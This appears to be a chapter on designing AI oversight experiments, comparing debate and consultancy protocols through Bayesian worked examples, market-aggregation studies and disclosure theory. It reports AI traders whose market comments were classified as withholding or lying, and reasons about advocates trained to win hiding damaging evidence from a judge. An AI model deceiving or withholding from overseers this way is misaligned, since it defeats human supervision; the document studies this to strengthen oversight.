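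The experimenter can calculate these numbers before recruiting anyone and use them to catch a bad design. Wu and colleagues describe a hypothetical study in which participants look at a temperature forecast and decide whether to salt a parking lot. Participants lose 100 points for failing to salt before a freeze and 10 for salting unnecessarily. A rational agent expects −7.96 points without looking at the forecast and −5.69 after looking. If participants get a dollar per decision plus a cent for every point, looking raises their expected pay from 92 cents to about 94. That gives them little reason to use the forecast, and if they ignored it, the researchers might wrongly conclude that it was badly presented.

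An oversight experiment needs one more benchmark, because the judge sees a transcript rather than the signals. If $L$ is the expected error of each forecast, the judge's total shortfall is the sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{judge}} - L_{\text{full}} = \underbrace{(L_{\text{transcript}} - L_{\text{full}})}_{\text{communication loss}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{judge}} - L_{\text{transcript}})}_{\text{judgment loss}}$$

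$L_{\text{full}}$ is the error from reporting the full-information posterior, and $L_{\text{transcript}}$ is the error from reporting the transcript posterior. Communication loss goes up when the protocol withholds useful signals from the judge, and judgment loss goes up when the judge misreads what the advocates showed. Reducing communication loss requires a different protocol, while reducing judgment loss requires a better judge, or at least better instructions.

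Neither loss can be negative on average, though a lucky judge can beat the ideal on a single draw. For the communication loss, this is because the advocates know only the six signals, so whatever they show is at best a complete account of them. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a similar result about explanations of an AI system's predictions. An explanation computed from the input and the prediction can't improve the decisions of a rational agent who already has both, but it can still help people, who often don't use all the information in the input. Presumably, an advocate's arguments in a task like this one could likewise help a human judge interpret the signals but would not help a perfect judge who had seen all six.

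The formal model in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) compares a Bayesian judge's error with and without the debaters' messages. Debate can help that judge only if the messages carry information about the answer beyond what the judge's own signals provide.

### One draw, worked through

Suppose four signals favor A and two favor B, so the full-information posterior for A is 0.845. The ideal judge accounts for how the advocates choose which signals to show. The counting judge applies Bayes' rule correctly to the signals shown but treats them as a random sample.

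In a debate, the judges see three signals for A and two for B. The ideal judge infers that only two signals favor B, because the debater for B would have shown a third if there had been one. The other four must then favor A, so the ideal answer is 0.845. The counting judge subtracts the two signals for B from the three for A, which leaves one for A, and answers 0.70.

If the judges hear only a consultant for A, they see three signals for A. The ideal judge knows that the consultant can show three such signals whenever at least three of the six favor A. This happens with probability 0.930 if A is true and 0.256 if B is true, so the transcript posterior is 0.930 / (0.930 + 0.256), or 0.784. The counting judge counts three signals for A and none against, and assigns A a probability of 0.927.

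On this draw, the counting judge gets closer to 0.845 after hearing the consultant than after hearing the debate. But if the coin had assigned the consultant to B, the consultant would have shown two signals for B, and the counting judge would have put the probability of A at 0.155. The ideal judge would have noticed that the third signal was missing and put the probability at 0.845. Because a single draw can make either protocol look better, comparing them requires averaging over every draw, weighted by its probability.

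### The average over all draws

For the ideal judge in a consultancy, the calculation goes like this. The consultant shows three favorable signals in 59.3% of draws, and the expected error in those cases is 0.784 × 0.216, or 0.169. The draws in which the consultant can show only two, one or no signals contribute much less, because the judge can then tell exactly how many signals favor each side. Altogether the expected error is 0.131. (It is the same whichever side the consultant takes, because A and B are symmetric.)

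| Protocol and judge | Expected squared error | Communication loss | Judgment loss | Share of the value of information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 0.250 | – | – | 0% | 0.500 |
| Debate, ideal judge | 0.107 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.837 |
| Debate, counting judge | 0.120 | 0 | 0.013 | 91% | 0.837 |
| Consultancy, ideal judge | 0.131 | 0.024 | 0 | 84% | 0.837 |
| Consultancy, counting judge | 0.318 | 0.024 | 0.187 | −48% | 0.529 |

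Three of the four combinations of protocol and judge have the same accuracy, even though their errors differ. An experiment that recorded only verdicts would show that an ideal judge does equally well with debate and consultancy, and that the counting judge does as well as the ideal judge in a debate.

The information the consultant withholds affects only how confident the judge should be. Without it, the ideal judge can't distinguish an even split from a majority for A. Choosing A is right when there's a majority for A, and either choice is right half the time when the signals split evenly, so the confusion doesn't make the judge's verdicts less accurate. But the judge reports a confidence of 0.784 both when the real odds are even and when they are better than 160 to 1. That difference would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to shut down a plant or only schedule an inspection.

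When the counting judge errs in a debate, it is always underconfident. The limit of three reduces the evidence from the side that has more, so the judge gives a probability of 0.70 when the correct one is 0.845, and 0.845 when the correct one is 0.967. The judge stays on the correct side of 0.5, so its verdicts don't change.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, also argue that researchers should examine what a transcript conveys as well as the verdict, though for a different reason. Even when debaters make only correct claims and the verdict is correct, they can influence what the judge learns about other matters by choosing which claims to present and in what order.

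Most of debate's advantage in this example comes from protecting a naive judge. Switching from consultancy to debate reduces the ideal judge's error by 0.024 and the counting judge's by 0.198, about eight times as much. The counting judge does better after a debate than the ideal judge does after a consultancy, because the opponent's signals cancel most of the bias without any correction by the judge. With a consultant, the counting judge sides with the assigned answer whenever the consultant has anything to show. Its error is then 0.318, which is worse than the 0.250 it would get by ignoring the consultant and always saying 0.5.

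So if a real experiment found that debate beat consultancy by a wide margin, the result might mainly reflect the judges' naivety. Judges who learned to discount one-sided evidence could make consultancy nearly as good, which would be useful to know because debate needs a second advocate. But if naive judges are hard to train or replace, the purpose of an oversight protocol may be to protect them from one-sided evidence.

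Whether an experimenter can correct judgment loss depends on its kind. Wu and colleagues distinguish belief loss, where people fail to respond differently to different evidence, from optimization loss, where they do respond differently but not with the best answer. All of the counting judge's loss is optimization loss. When a consultant for A shows two signals, for example, this judge always reports 0.845, but A is true only 15.5% of the time. An experimenter with enough past answers could eliminate this loss by replacing each report with how often A was true when the judge gave it. No similar correction works for belief loss, because if a judge gives the same answer to strong and weak evidence, the answer doesn't show which the judge saw. To tell the two kinds of loss apart, the experimenter needs people to report probabilities. In the parking-lot study, salting is the better choice whenever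 the chance of a freeze is above roughly 10%, so the decision to salt doesn't reveal whether someone thought the chance was 11% or 90%.

### Whether real judges just count

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, found many people who behave like the counting judge. In his experiment, a computer draws six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and the participant has to estimate their average. The participant sees one number and guesses whether the average is above or below 100. The computer then shows all the remaining numbers on the side the participant guessed, adding others only if needed to show at least three. Participants know this rule and must answer questions about it correctly before starting.

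If the first number is 130 and the participant guesses "above", the computer then shows 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130, but the two missing numbers must be below 100. The possible numbers below 100 average 70, so the best estimate is 110. A control group received the same information with every missing number displayed as a 70 or a 130, and gave very different estimates.

When Enke classified participants by their most typical answer, 60% were either exactly right or ignored the missing numbers completely. Among participants who answered consistently enough for their approach to be identified, this rose to 87%. This suggests that a group of human judges would be more a mixture of ideal and counting judges than a group who all discount a little. The group's average error could then describe nearly everyone in it poorly.

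Enke also found that a simple reminder to think about the unseen numbers cut the neglect by about half, and that making the calculation harder increased it. His explanation is that people often don't think of the missing evidence. If so, better instructions could close some of the gap between the ideal and the counting judge.

The computer in this experiment is a kind of consultant with a known rule, so the experiment is one of the closest existing tests of how a judge handles selected evidence. However, the computer has no opponent, and it tailors its evidence to the participant's first guess instead of arguing for an assigned answer. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong evidence of the same neglect in an investment game where people learn from other people's outcomes, so the neglect doesn't seem to depend on the details of Enke's task.

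### How much each advocate may show

The limit of three signals looks like a minor detail, but the results depend on it heavily. These are the expected squared errors with other limits:

| Signals each advocate may show | Debate, ideal judge | Debate, counting judge | Consultancy, ideal judge | Consultancy, counting judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.153 | 0.178 | 0.188 | 0.308 |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.120 | 0.131 | 0.318 |
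| 6 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.319 |

With no effective limit, an ideal judge does as well with a consultant as with a debate. The consultant shows every signal for its own side, and the judge infers that the rest favor the other side. The extra signals don't help the counting judge in a consultancy, where its error stays at about 0.32. In a debate, however, the counting judge matches the ideal judge, because the two advocates together now show all six signals and leave nothing to infer. A longer transcript can therefore help a lot or not at all, depending on the protocol and the judge.

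With a limit of two, even the ideal judge's accuracy falls to 0.705 in both protocols. In a debate, the judge sees two signals on each side whether the draw was four to two, three to three or two to four, so it can only guess in these cases, which make up 57% of draws. Its accuracy is hardly better than the 0.70 that a single randomly chosen signal would give. Its squared error is much lower, though, at 0.153 against 0.210, because the judge can be very confident when the draw is lopsided.

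These limits assume that advocates don't care which of their favorable signals they show. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) uses a similar model to show that a listener who commits to a rule in advance can make fewer mistakes by restricting which combinations of signals to accept. The question has five aspects, each favoring one side or the other, and the right answer is the side with the majority. If a single speaker may present two aspects and the listener accepts any two that support the speaker, the listener is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases. The mistakes fall to 4 if the listener requires both aspects to come from the first three or both from the last two. A speaker whose side has the majority can always meet this requirement, but a speaker with only two supporting aspects usually can't.

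Their comparison of debates is equally relevant to choosing a protocol. If two debaters each present one aspect at the same time, the listener makes 5 mistakes even under the best possible rule, which is worse than hearing one speaker. If the second debater can answer the first, the listener makes only 3 under the best rule. All three formats give the listener two pieces of evidence, so the number of mistakes differs only because of who speaks, in what order, and what the listener requires of them.

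Suppose judges in the six-signal debate are right 70% of the time when each debater is limited to two signals. The calculation shows that no amount of retraining would noticeably raise the judges' accuracy under those rules, but allowing each debater a third signal would raise the highest achievable accuracy to 84%.

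## Choosing how hard the signals are to combine

The six signals in the worked example are easy to combine because they are all equally reliable, so a judge who sees them all only has to count. An experimenter can make the task much harder by changing who holds which signal, or what the signals mean together, while keeping the full set just as informative. Economists have found that details like these can determine whether a market pools its traders' information at all.

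### Clues that give the answer only together

Plott and Sunder (1988), in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, tested whether trading could bring together information that no single trader had. Their traders bought and sold an asset whose payout depended on which of three states, X, Y or Z, had occurred. Before trading, each trader learned one state that hadn't occurred. If the state was X, half the traders learned that it wasn't Y and half learned that it wasn't Z. Two traders with different clues could have worked out the state by comparing clues, but the rules didn't let them talk. They could only make offers, accept offers from others and watch the prices.

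Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, give the example of an asset equally likely to pay 50, 240 or 490 francs (the currency of the experiment). A trader who knows that it won't pay 240 values it at 270, halfway between 50 and 490. A trader who knows that it won't pay 490 values it at 145, and one who knows that it won't pay 50 values it at 365.

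Under the prior-information model, traders use their own clue and learn nothing from the trading. Those with the highest estimate will buy from anyone who asks for less, so the price settles at that estimate. Under the rational-expectations model, everyone trades as though they knew all the clues, so the price equals the true payout.

| True payout | What the two groups think it's worth | Prior-information price | Rational-expectations price |
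|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 270 and 145 | 270 | 50 |
| 240 | 365 and 145 | 365 | 240 |
| 490 | 365 and 270 | 365 | 490 |

The price can fall to 50 even though half the traders start out thinking the asset is worth 270. A trader who knew that it wouldn't pay 50 would offer up to 365. If nobody offers more than 270, the others can infer that nobody has that clue, which can only happen if the asset pays 50. They have to draw this conclusion from a missing offer, much as the ideal judge in the six-signal debate has to draw one from a signal that nobody showed.

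### The same clues in different markets

Plott and Sunder gave out clues in this way in three series of markets that differed in what people traded. One series had a single asset, which paid different traders different amounts in the same state. Another also paid traders different amounts but had three assets, called contingent claims, each of which paid only if a particular state occurred. The remaining series had a single asset that paid every trader the same amount in a given state. In theory, prices should have revealed the state in all three series.

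In the experiments reported in Plott and Sunder's 1983 working paper, the market combined traders' signals when they traded contingent claims or when the asset paid every trader the same amount. It failed to do so when they traded a single asset that paid different traders different amounts. In one of the failures, prices drifted upward and then stayed about the same whatever the state was. In the last five periods of one success, average prices almost exactly matched the true payouts. The payouts were 240, 240, 50, 490 and 490 francs, and the average prices were 240, 240, 50, 489 and 489.

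Plott and Sunder suspected that traders need to be able to tell why other people are trading. Traders in these markets knew only their own payouts, so when payouts differed, a high offer could have come from someone with good news or from someone with a higher payout. Contingent claims make trades easier to interpret, because anyone who knows the state isn't Y has an obvious reason to sell the asset that pays only in Y.

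The successes came from just five markets. Corgnet and colleagues preregistered a replication, recruited 144 students and ran each of the five markets four times. They compared the rational-expectations model with the prior-information model and a more cautious one, in which traders pay only what they are certain to get back. The rational-expectations model didn't outperform both alternatives on any of the three price measures. On average, prices were significantly further from its predictions than from the prior-information model's.

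Corgnet and colleagues then tested a market with both contingent claims and equal payouts, the combination that Plott and Sunder had left out. In all eight sessions, prices were closer to the rational-expectations prediction than to either alternative.

| What people traded | Payouts | Plott and Sunder | Corgnet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One asset | Different | Failed | Not tested |
| One asset per state | Different | Worked (2 markets) | Failed (8 sessions) |
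| One asset | Equal | Worked (3 markets) | Failed (12 sessions) |
| One asset per state | Equal | Not tested | Worked (8 sessions) |

Corgnet and colleagues calculate that someone who initially gave the rational-expectations model a 50% chance of beating the prior-information model should have raised that to 95% after the original results, then lowered it to 0.2% after the replication. This assumes that any real effect is as large as the original one appeared to be, so a smaller effect is still possible. They also warn that their own success needs replicating, since the original looked just as convincing. Even within that success, the average gap between the price and the prediction ranged from 0.4 to 108 francs across sessions.

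It isn't clear why the original markets worked. Corgnet and colleagues followed the original procedures closely but recruited traders from a different university, and they suggest that the original ones may have been more sophisticated. The published version of their paper, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2022), concludes that this kind of pooling is fragile and that people should expect it only in limited circumstances.

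Forsythe and Lundholm (1990), in *Information Aggregation in an Experimental Market*, had similarly found that prices reached the rational-expectations level when traders had experience and everyone knew everyone's payouts, but that neither condition was enough alone. This fits the replication, where eight of the failed sessions used experienced traders who saw only their own payouts.

More recent evidence supports combining contingent claims with equal payouts. Choo, Kaplan and Zhou (2025) used both in *Intermediaries and Information Aggregation in Fragmented Markets*. They put two groups of traders, each with half the information, in separate markets where neither group could see the other's prices. Only intermediaries with no clues of their own could trade in both markets. Prices still came to reveal the state once traders had some experience.

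However, a yes-or-no verdict on whether a market pools information leaves out how much it pools. In *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, Page and Siemroth (2021) used many experimental markets to estimate the fraction of traders' information that ends up in prices. Prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information. An oversight experiment could show the same pattern. If the judge and the advocates all see most of the signals, a protocol can score well while bringing out little of what only one side knows.

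### Four levels of difficulty for AI traders

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) ran markets with language models as traders and varied how hard the signals were to combine. Three AI traders bet on whether a company's profits would pass a threshold. Three hidden signals together fully determined the answer. Each showed whether sales in one country had been high, and was equally likely to be yes or no.

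The traders took turns, and each turn counted as a round. An automated market maker quoted a price between 0 and 1 for a share that paid £1 if the answer was yes. It used a market scoring rule, which pays traders for improving on the previous price. With the settings Galanis chose, a trader who moves the price from *p* to *q* earns

$$£100 \times (\ln q - \ln p) \text{ if the answer is yes}, \qquad £100 \times (\ln(1-q) - \ln(1-p)) \text{ if it is no.}$$

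For example, a trader who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.75 earns about £41 if the answer is yes and loses about £69 if it is no. The rule comes from the logarithmic score, so a trader who cares only about the current round does best on average by moving the price to the probability they actually believe. The other traders can then see that probability in the price and try to work out which signal led to it.

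In three of the four structures, each trader knew the signal for one country. In the hardest structure, each knew the signals for the other two countries but not for their own.

| Structure | The answer is yes if | Actual signals | Prices if everyone reasons perfectly | Last trader's probability for the correct answer, from own signals only | Median market's probability for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
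| Easy | At least two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | 0.75 | About 1 |
| Medium | All three are yes | Yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | 1 | About 1 |
| Hard | All three are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | Exactly two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the easy structure, the first trader has a yes signal, and the answer is yes if at least one more signal is yes, so they move the price to 0.75. The second trader can tell from this price that the first signal is yes. Since the second signal is also yes, the answer must be yes, and they move the price to 1.

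The very hard structure takes much more reasoning. The first trader sees two yeses, for countries B and C. The answer depends on A, so the trader moves the price to 0.5. The price would have gone to 0 if B and C had both been no, so everyone now knows that at least one of them is yes. The second trader sees yes for A and C but doesn't know B, so leaves the price at 0.5. The third trader sees yes for A and B and has to work out C from the second trader's decision to leave the price unchanged. If C had been no, the second trader would have known that B was yes, concluded that exactly two signals were yes and moved the price to 1. So C must be yes, which makes all three signals yes and the answer no.

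This is a version of a well-known puzzle in which people work out the color of their own hats from what others fail to announce. The models described the puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked them about it separately, but none of the traders seemed to recognize it in the market. A tester can't assume that a model that has read about a problem will recognize it when the wording changes.

Galanis formed twelve teams from eight models and ran 1,772 markets in January 2026. The median results, in the last column of the table, clearly got worse as the structure got harder. The column beside it gives what the last trader could have concluded from their own signals. In the medium structure, the last trader holds the only "no" and can settle the question alone, so the market can succeed without combining any signals. The median hard market did combine signals, since it reached 0.73 when the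 last trader's own signal justified only 0.25. The median very hard market ended at the same value any of its traders would have reached alone.

Even the 0.73 may overstate how well the weaker models did. Their markets drifted toward a price of about 0.75 in both the hard and the very hard structure, although the answer was yes in the hard structure and no in the very hard one. Galanis attributes their apparent success in the hard structure to noisy trading. Each structure always used the same actual signals, so a general lean toward yes could look like skill in one structure and failure in another. A tester can avoid this by redrawing the state each time.

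Medians also don't show how bad the worst markets were. In the very hard structure, the mean squared error was as high as 0.43, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 0.5. Many of these markets gave a high probability to the wrong answer.

Letting the traders post public comments made no measurable difference to accuracy, and neither did running the markets for six or nine rounds instead of three. These null results are fairly informative because, by Galanis's estimate, the experiment could have detected an effect as small as 7% of the standard deviation in market error for comments and about 17% for duration.

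These traders' results left plenty of room for comments to help, although in theory perfectly rational traders would pool all their information through trading alone. In the very hard structure, an honest comment from the first trader would have given the other two the answer. But the comments were cheap talk, meaning that traders faced no penalty for lying, and traders who reveal what they know help their competitors profit from it. Galanis had another AI model classify the comments, and it labeled more of them as withholding or lying in each of the harder structures than in the easy one.

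In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were then among the most capable models. The share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the right answer rose from 69% to 81% in the easy structure and from 69% to 100% in the medium one. In the hard structure it was 51%, compared with 44% for the four most capable teams in January.

On the very hard structure, by contrast, the share of markets that ended close to the right answer went from 19% to 17%. The share that were confidently wrong fell from 30% to 10%, while the share that ended near 0.5 rose from 38% to 66%. More capable models had mostly learned to avoid bad bets. This would be valuable in a judge, because someone who sees 0.5 knows to look further, but it doesn't extract the answer from the evidence. Stronger models have come out since April, so the difficulty at which models fail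 may well have changed.

### Evidence that means nothing on its own

All four of Galanis's structures meet a condition under which markets should succeed in theory. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, calls an asset separable if traders can't all get stuck on the same uninformative estimate. More exactly, an asset with value *X* is non-separable if there is some prior and some number *v* for which

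$$E[X \mid \text{what trader } i \text{ knows}] = v$$

for every trader in every possible state, even though *X* differs from *v* in at least one of those states.

Suppose a pump fails if exactly one of its two valves is open, and each valve is equally likely to be open or shut. One person checks the first valve and another checks the second. Whatever they find, each will honestly put the probability of failure at 0.5. They can repeat these estimates forever without learning anything, although their combined findings would tell them whether the pump fails. Ostrovsky uses an example with the same structure.

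Ostrovsky proves that if an asset is separable, its price converges in every equilibrium to the value implied by all the traders' information, even when traders plan ahead and would like to hide what they know. If the asset isn't separable, then for some prior there is an equilibrium in which the price stays wrong. An asset is separable if it pays in only one state or if its value is the sum of the traders' signals. The probability of A in the six-signal example is also separable, because it always rises with the number of signals for A.

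Galanis's results show that separability is far from guaranteeing that traders will find the answer. The theorem is about equilibrium, where every trader reasons perfectly about all the others, and the AI traders in the hardest structure didn't. Separability is still worth checking in advance, because if the answer isn't separable and the participants exchange only probabilities, even perfect reasoning may not lead them to it, and the tester shouldn't blame them for failing.

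### Four choices for an oversight experiment

Traders in these markets have to infer signals from prices, but a judge in an oversight experiment can often see the signals directly. Anyone who read both of Plott and Sunder's clues would solve the task immediately. How much of the difficulty carries over to a judge therefore depends on what the protocol lets the advocates show. No one appears to have varied all of the following features in an experiment with advocates and a judge, so their effects there are partly conjecture.

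One choice is whether the signals together settle the answer. They do in Plott and Sunder's markets and in Galanis's, which makes the results easy to interpret because the full-information posterior is always 0 or 1 and every error comes from the protocol or the judge. But such a task can't test whether the judge is overconfident when even the full set of signals leaves doubt. A judge who sees every signal and always reports complete certainty in the likelier side will get a perfect score. With the six signals, that judge would have an expected squared error of 0.163, when the best possible is 0.107. Real supervision usually involves evidence that leaves some doubt, so at least part of the experiment should too.

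The tester also has to decide how the signals relate to each other. These are the expected squared errors of an ideal judge who sees none, one or both of two signals, when the two answers are equally likely:

| The two signals | Sees neither | Sees one | Sees both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each 70% reliable | 0.250 | 0.210 | 0.181 |
| 70% reliable, but the second copies the first | 0.250 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
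| Informative only together, like the valves | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |

Overlapping signals test whether the judge notices that two pieces of evidence have the same origin, such as two inspection reports that rely on one sensor. A judge who treats the reports as independent has an expected error of 0.231, and would have done better with only one report. Overlap is common in practice, and an advocate who is short of evidence has an incentive to present the same fact twice.

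Signals that matter only together test whether a protocol passes on evidence or just opinions. If two experts tell the judge only how likely the pump is to fail, both will say 0.5 and the judge will learn nothing, but if they report the positions of the valves, the judge will know the answer. A judge who can see only one of the two signals gets more than half of the available improvement when the signals are independent, but none of it when they matter only together.

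Finally, the tester can vary how much the judge has to infer from the advocates' behavior. If the advocates show every signal, the judge doesn't need to think about their behavior. In the six-signal consultancy, the judge has to ask why the consultant showed two signals when three were allowed. The task would be harder still if the second debater saw only some of the signals and had to decide whether to challenge the first debater's claim. Before treating the second debater's silence as agreement, the judge would have to work out what that debater knew and what they had concluded from the first debater's choices. People struggle with this sort of reasoning. In one experiment that Galanis cites, 93% of people made rational choices themselves, but only 44% reasoned three levels deep and 22% four.

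A useful check is to run the same draws twice, once with the judge inferring some of the signals and once with all of them visible. If the judge does well only when all the signals are visible, the problem is inferring them from the advocates. If the judge does badly both times, they can't combine the signals even when they have them all.

### Why one structure isn't enough

A tester who used only Galanis's medium structure in April would have concluded that AI traders pool information perfectly. One who used only the very hard structure would have concluded that they barely pool it at all, and that three months of progress had made no difference. Each would have been right about the task they used, but neither could have told from their own result how narrowly it applied.

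Using several structures also guards against tuning the task until the protocol works. Plott and Sunder expected their first markets to succeed, and when those failed, they designed new ones that did. They reported all of this openly, and redesigning after a failure is a reasonable way to find out whether markets can ever pool information. But it favors designs that worked by chance in a few tries, and the replication suggests that this may have happened here. Someone who adjusts the signals until debate beats consultancy should run the final version again with new judges and report the versions in which debate lost.

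The market experiments suggest that changing one feature of a simple structure at a time can miss features that matter only in combination. In the replication, markets with only contingent claims or only equal payouts failed, while markets with both worked in every session. Forsythe and Lundholm's traders needed both experience and knowledge of each other's payouts. A tester who started from a market with neither feature of a pair and tested each one alone would have concluded that neither mattered.

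The number of combinations to test grows quickly, since four features with two settings each already make 16 structures for every protocol. Crossing only the features that seem likely to depend on each other takes fewer tests. The limit on what each advocate may show and whether the signals matter only together would be a good pair to start with. Under a limit of one signal, the judge loses little useful information if the signals are independent, but loses all of it if they matter only together, as with the valves.

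## Adding advocates who want to win

A trader makes money by moving the price toward the truth, but an advocate gains by moving the judge toward a particular answer, whether or not it's true. Signals that traders pool could therefore stay hidden in a debate. The six-signal example avoided this issue by assuming that advocates show every favorable signal they have room for and never an unfavorable one. What advocates would reveal without that assumption depends mostly on what the rules allow, and economists have a model for each of the main cases.

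| Rule of the protocol | Economic model | What an ideal judge learns |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant can show any of its genuine evidence | Verifiable disclosure | Everything, if the judge knows what evidence the consultant has |
| Two debaters with the same evidence can show any of it | Disclosure by opposed parties | Everything, and so does a judge who takes the evidence at face value |
| Advocates with assigned answers make claims that nobody can check | Cheap talk | Nothing |
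| A consultant chooses a test in advance and must publish the result | Persuasion with commitment | As much as it suits the consultant to reveal |

### Evidence that an advocate can hide but not forge

In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom considers a seller who knows the quality of a product and can prove it or stay silent, but can't lie. Suppose quality is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5, and the seller wants the buyer's estimate to be as high as possible.

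If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would estimate 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 can do better by proving their quality, so they do. Silence then comes only from sellers with a 1, 2 or 3, and a buyer who hears nothing lowers the estimate to 2. Now sellers with a 3 want to speak up too, which lowers the estimate after silence to 1.5 and gives sellers with a 2 a reason to speak. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain, so a buyer who hears nothing can conclude that the quality is 1. Economists call this process unraveling. The buyer ends up learning every seller's quality, although sellers with a 1 or a 2 would have done better if everyone had stayed silent.

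The argument holds only if the buyer knows that the seller has proof. If sellers have proof only half the time, a silent seller may simply have none, so the unraveling stops early. Sellers who can prove a 1 or a 2 stay silent, and the buyer's estimate after silence is about 2.6. Proof must also be free, and the seller must have enough room to present it.

A consultancy with authenticated quotations from a hidden story meets these conditions poorly, because the judge doesn't know what else the consultant could have quoted. The six-signal consultancy comes closer, because the judge knows how many signals there are. Unraveling is complete if the consultant can show all six signals, but stops at three if the consultant can show only three.

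The theory also supports the assumption about how advocates choose. The ideal judge's confidence in the assigned answer rises with every favorable signal the consultant shows, so holding one back would hurt the consultant. Showing an unfavorable signal wouldn't help, as long as the judge doesn't reward the consultant for candor.

Real receivers are less suspicious of silence than Milgrom's buyer. Jin, Luca and Martin tested a game similar to the one above, where a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. Senders revealed high numbers and hid low ones. Without repeated feedback, many receivers guessed too high when the sender said nothing. Senders' beliefs about these guesses were accurate on average, so hiding a low number often made sense. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann describe the same pattern across several experiments, where unraveling is mostly incomplete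 and even people whose information is not the worst conceal it. Limited depth of reasoning can explain this, since each further round of unraveling requires thinking one more step about the other side.

An oversight experiment with a single consultant would therefore probably produce both kinds of loss. The consultant would hide some evidence because judges don't penalize omissions enough, and judges would draw the wrong conclusion from what is missing.

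### An opponent with the same evidence

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked what happens when the judge isn't sophisticated enough to be suspicious. They concluded that competition between interested parties can still lead the judge to the decision that full information would justify. This requires that whenever the judge is heading for a different decision, someone prefers the full-information decision and can prove the facts behind it. That person will then come forward, and the judge only needs to understand what they show.

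Two debaters who want opposite answers meet the first part of this condition automatically. If the judge is too confident in one answer, the debater for the other gains by correcting that. This is why the judge who simply counted signals in the six-signal debate matched the ideal judge once each debater could show all six.

The second part is more demanding. A tight limit on evidence can stop the opponent from proving enough, as it did in the six-signal debate with two signals each. The second part also fails if only one debater has the damaging fact, because the opponent can't reveal it. The hidden-passage debates gave both debaters the whole story, so they don't test this case. This case may matter a lot in practice, since an AI system could have information about its own work that another system would have trouble discovering.

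### Claims that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies cheap talk from an expert whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's. In its main example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, and all values are equally likely. The listener wants to choose an action equal to that number, while the expert wants the action to be higher than that by a fixed amount, called the bias.

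With a bias of 0.1, a precise report is useless because the expert would always exaggerate it. But the expert can credibly say whether the number is above or below 0.3. The listener responds to "below" with 0.15 and to "above" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. An expert who sees exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. The expert prefers 0.15 for any lower number and 0.65 for any higher one, so it has no reason to lie. The listener's expected squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.031. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the expert can't credibly convey anything.

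In an assigned consultancy, the consultant's and judge's interests are further apart than in any of these examples. The consultant wants the judge to believe the assigned answer as strongly as possible, whether or not it is true. If some statement made the judge more confident in that answer, the consultant would always say it, so an ideal judge would learn to ignore it.

Adding an opponent doesn't solve this problem. Suppose two debaters can make any claim and the judge can't check any of them. The debaters' rewards depend only on what the judge ends up believing, so they play the same game whether A or B is true. A zero-sum game has a fixed value, which is the average result each player can secure against a good opponent. The debater for A must therefore do equally well when A is true and when it is false, so the judge's average confidence in A is the same in both cases. If the judge reasons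 by Bayes' rule, this is possible only if the judge learns nothing from the debate.

So debate needs something that the judge can check, even if it's only a quotation, a line of arithmetic or the logic of an argument. Most real debates fall between verifiable disclosure and pure cheap talk. Vaccari (2023) studies this middle ground with two equally informed senders who want different things and lose some payoff if they misreport. If the loss is large enough, the decision maker can rely on them and always choose correctly. When the senders can gain from misreporting despite the loss, the decision maker may hear conflicting advice and choose wrongly. In an oversight protocol, the loss would come from the chance that the judge or the opponent catches a false claim.

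People are often more honest than the models predict. When experimenters put two expert witnesses in front of a juror, competition led the experts to tell the truth often enough to improve the juror's decisions. Counting on this with AI advocates trained to win would be risky, because training would tend to remove any honesty that lowers their reward.

In theory, competing senders can convey more information if their interests conflict with the receiver's on only some aspects of a question. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested a case where the truth has two parts and each of two senders has a reason to be honest about a different part. Receivers got more information from two senders than from one. Vespa and Wilson, in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, also used settings where full revelation was possible, but found that senders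 usually conveyed only part of the information. Senders exaggerated, and receivers used different rules of thumb for different senders. Debaters who care only about winning share no interests with the judge on any part of the question, so these results may be too optimistic for debate.

### Choosing a test before seeing the result

An advocate may also influence what evidence is produced. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and will convict if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses an investigation before knowing what it will find, and must report the result.

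A perfectly accurate investigation would produce convictions 30% of the time. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates 3/7 of the innocent. It incriminates the defendant with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7, or 0.6. Half of the people it incriminates are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the conviction rate doubles to 60% without the prosecutor hiding anything or fooling anyone.

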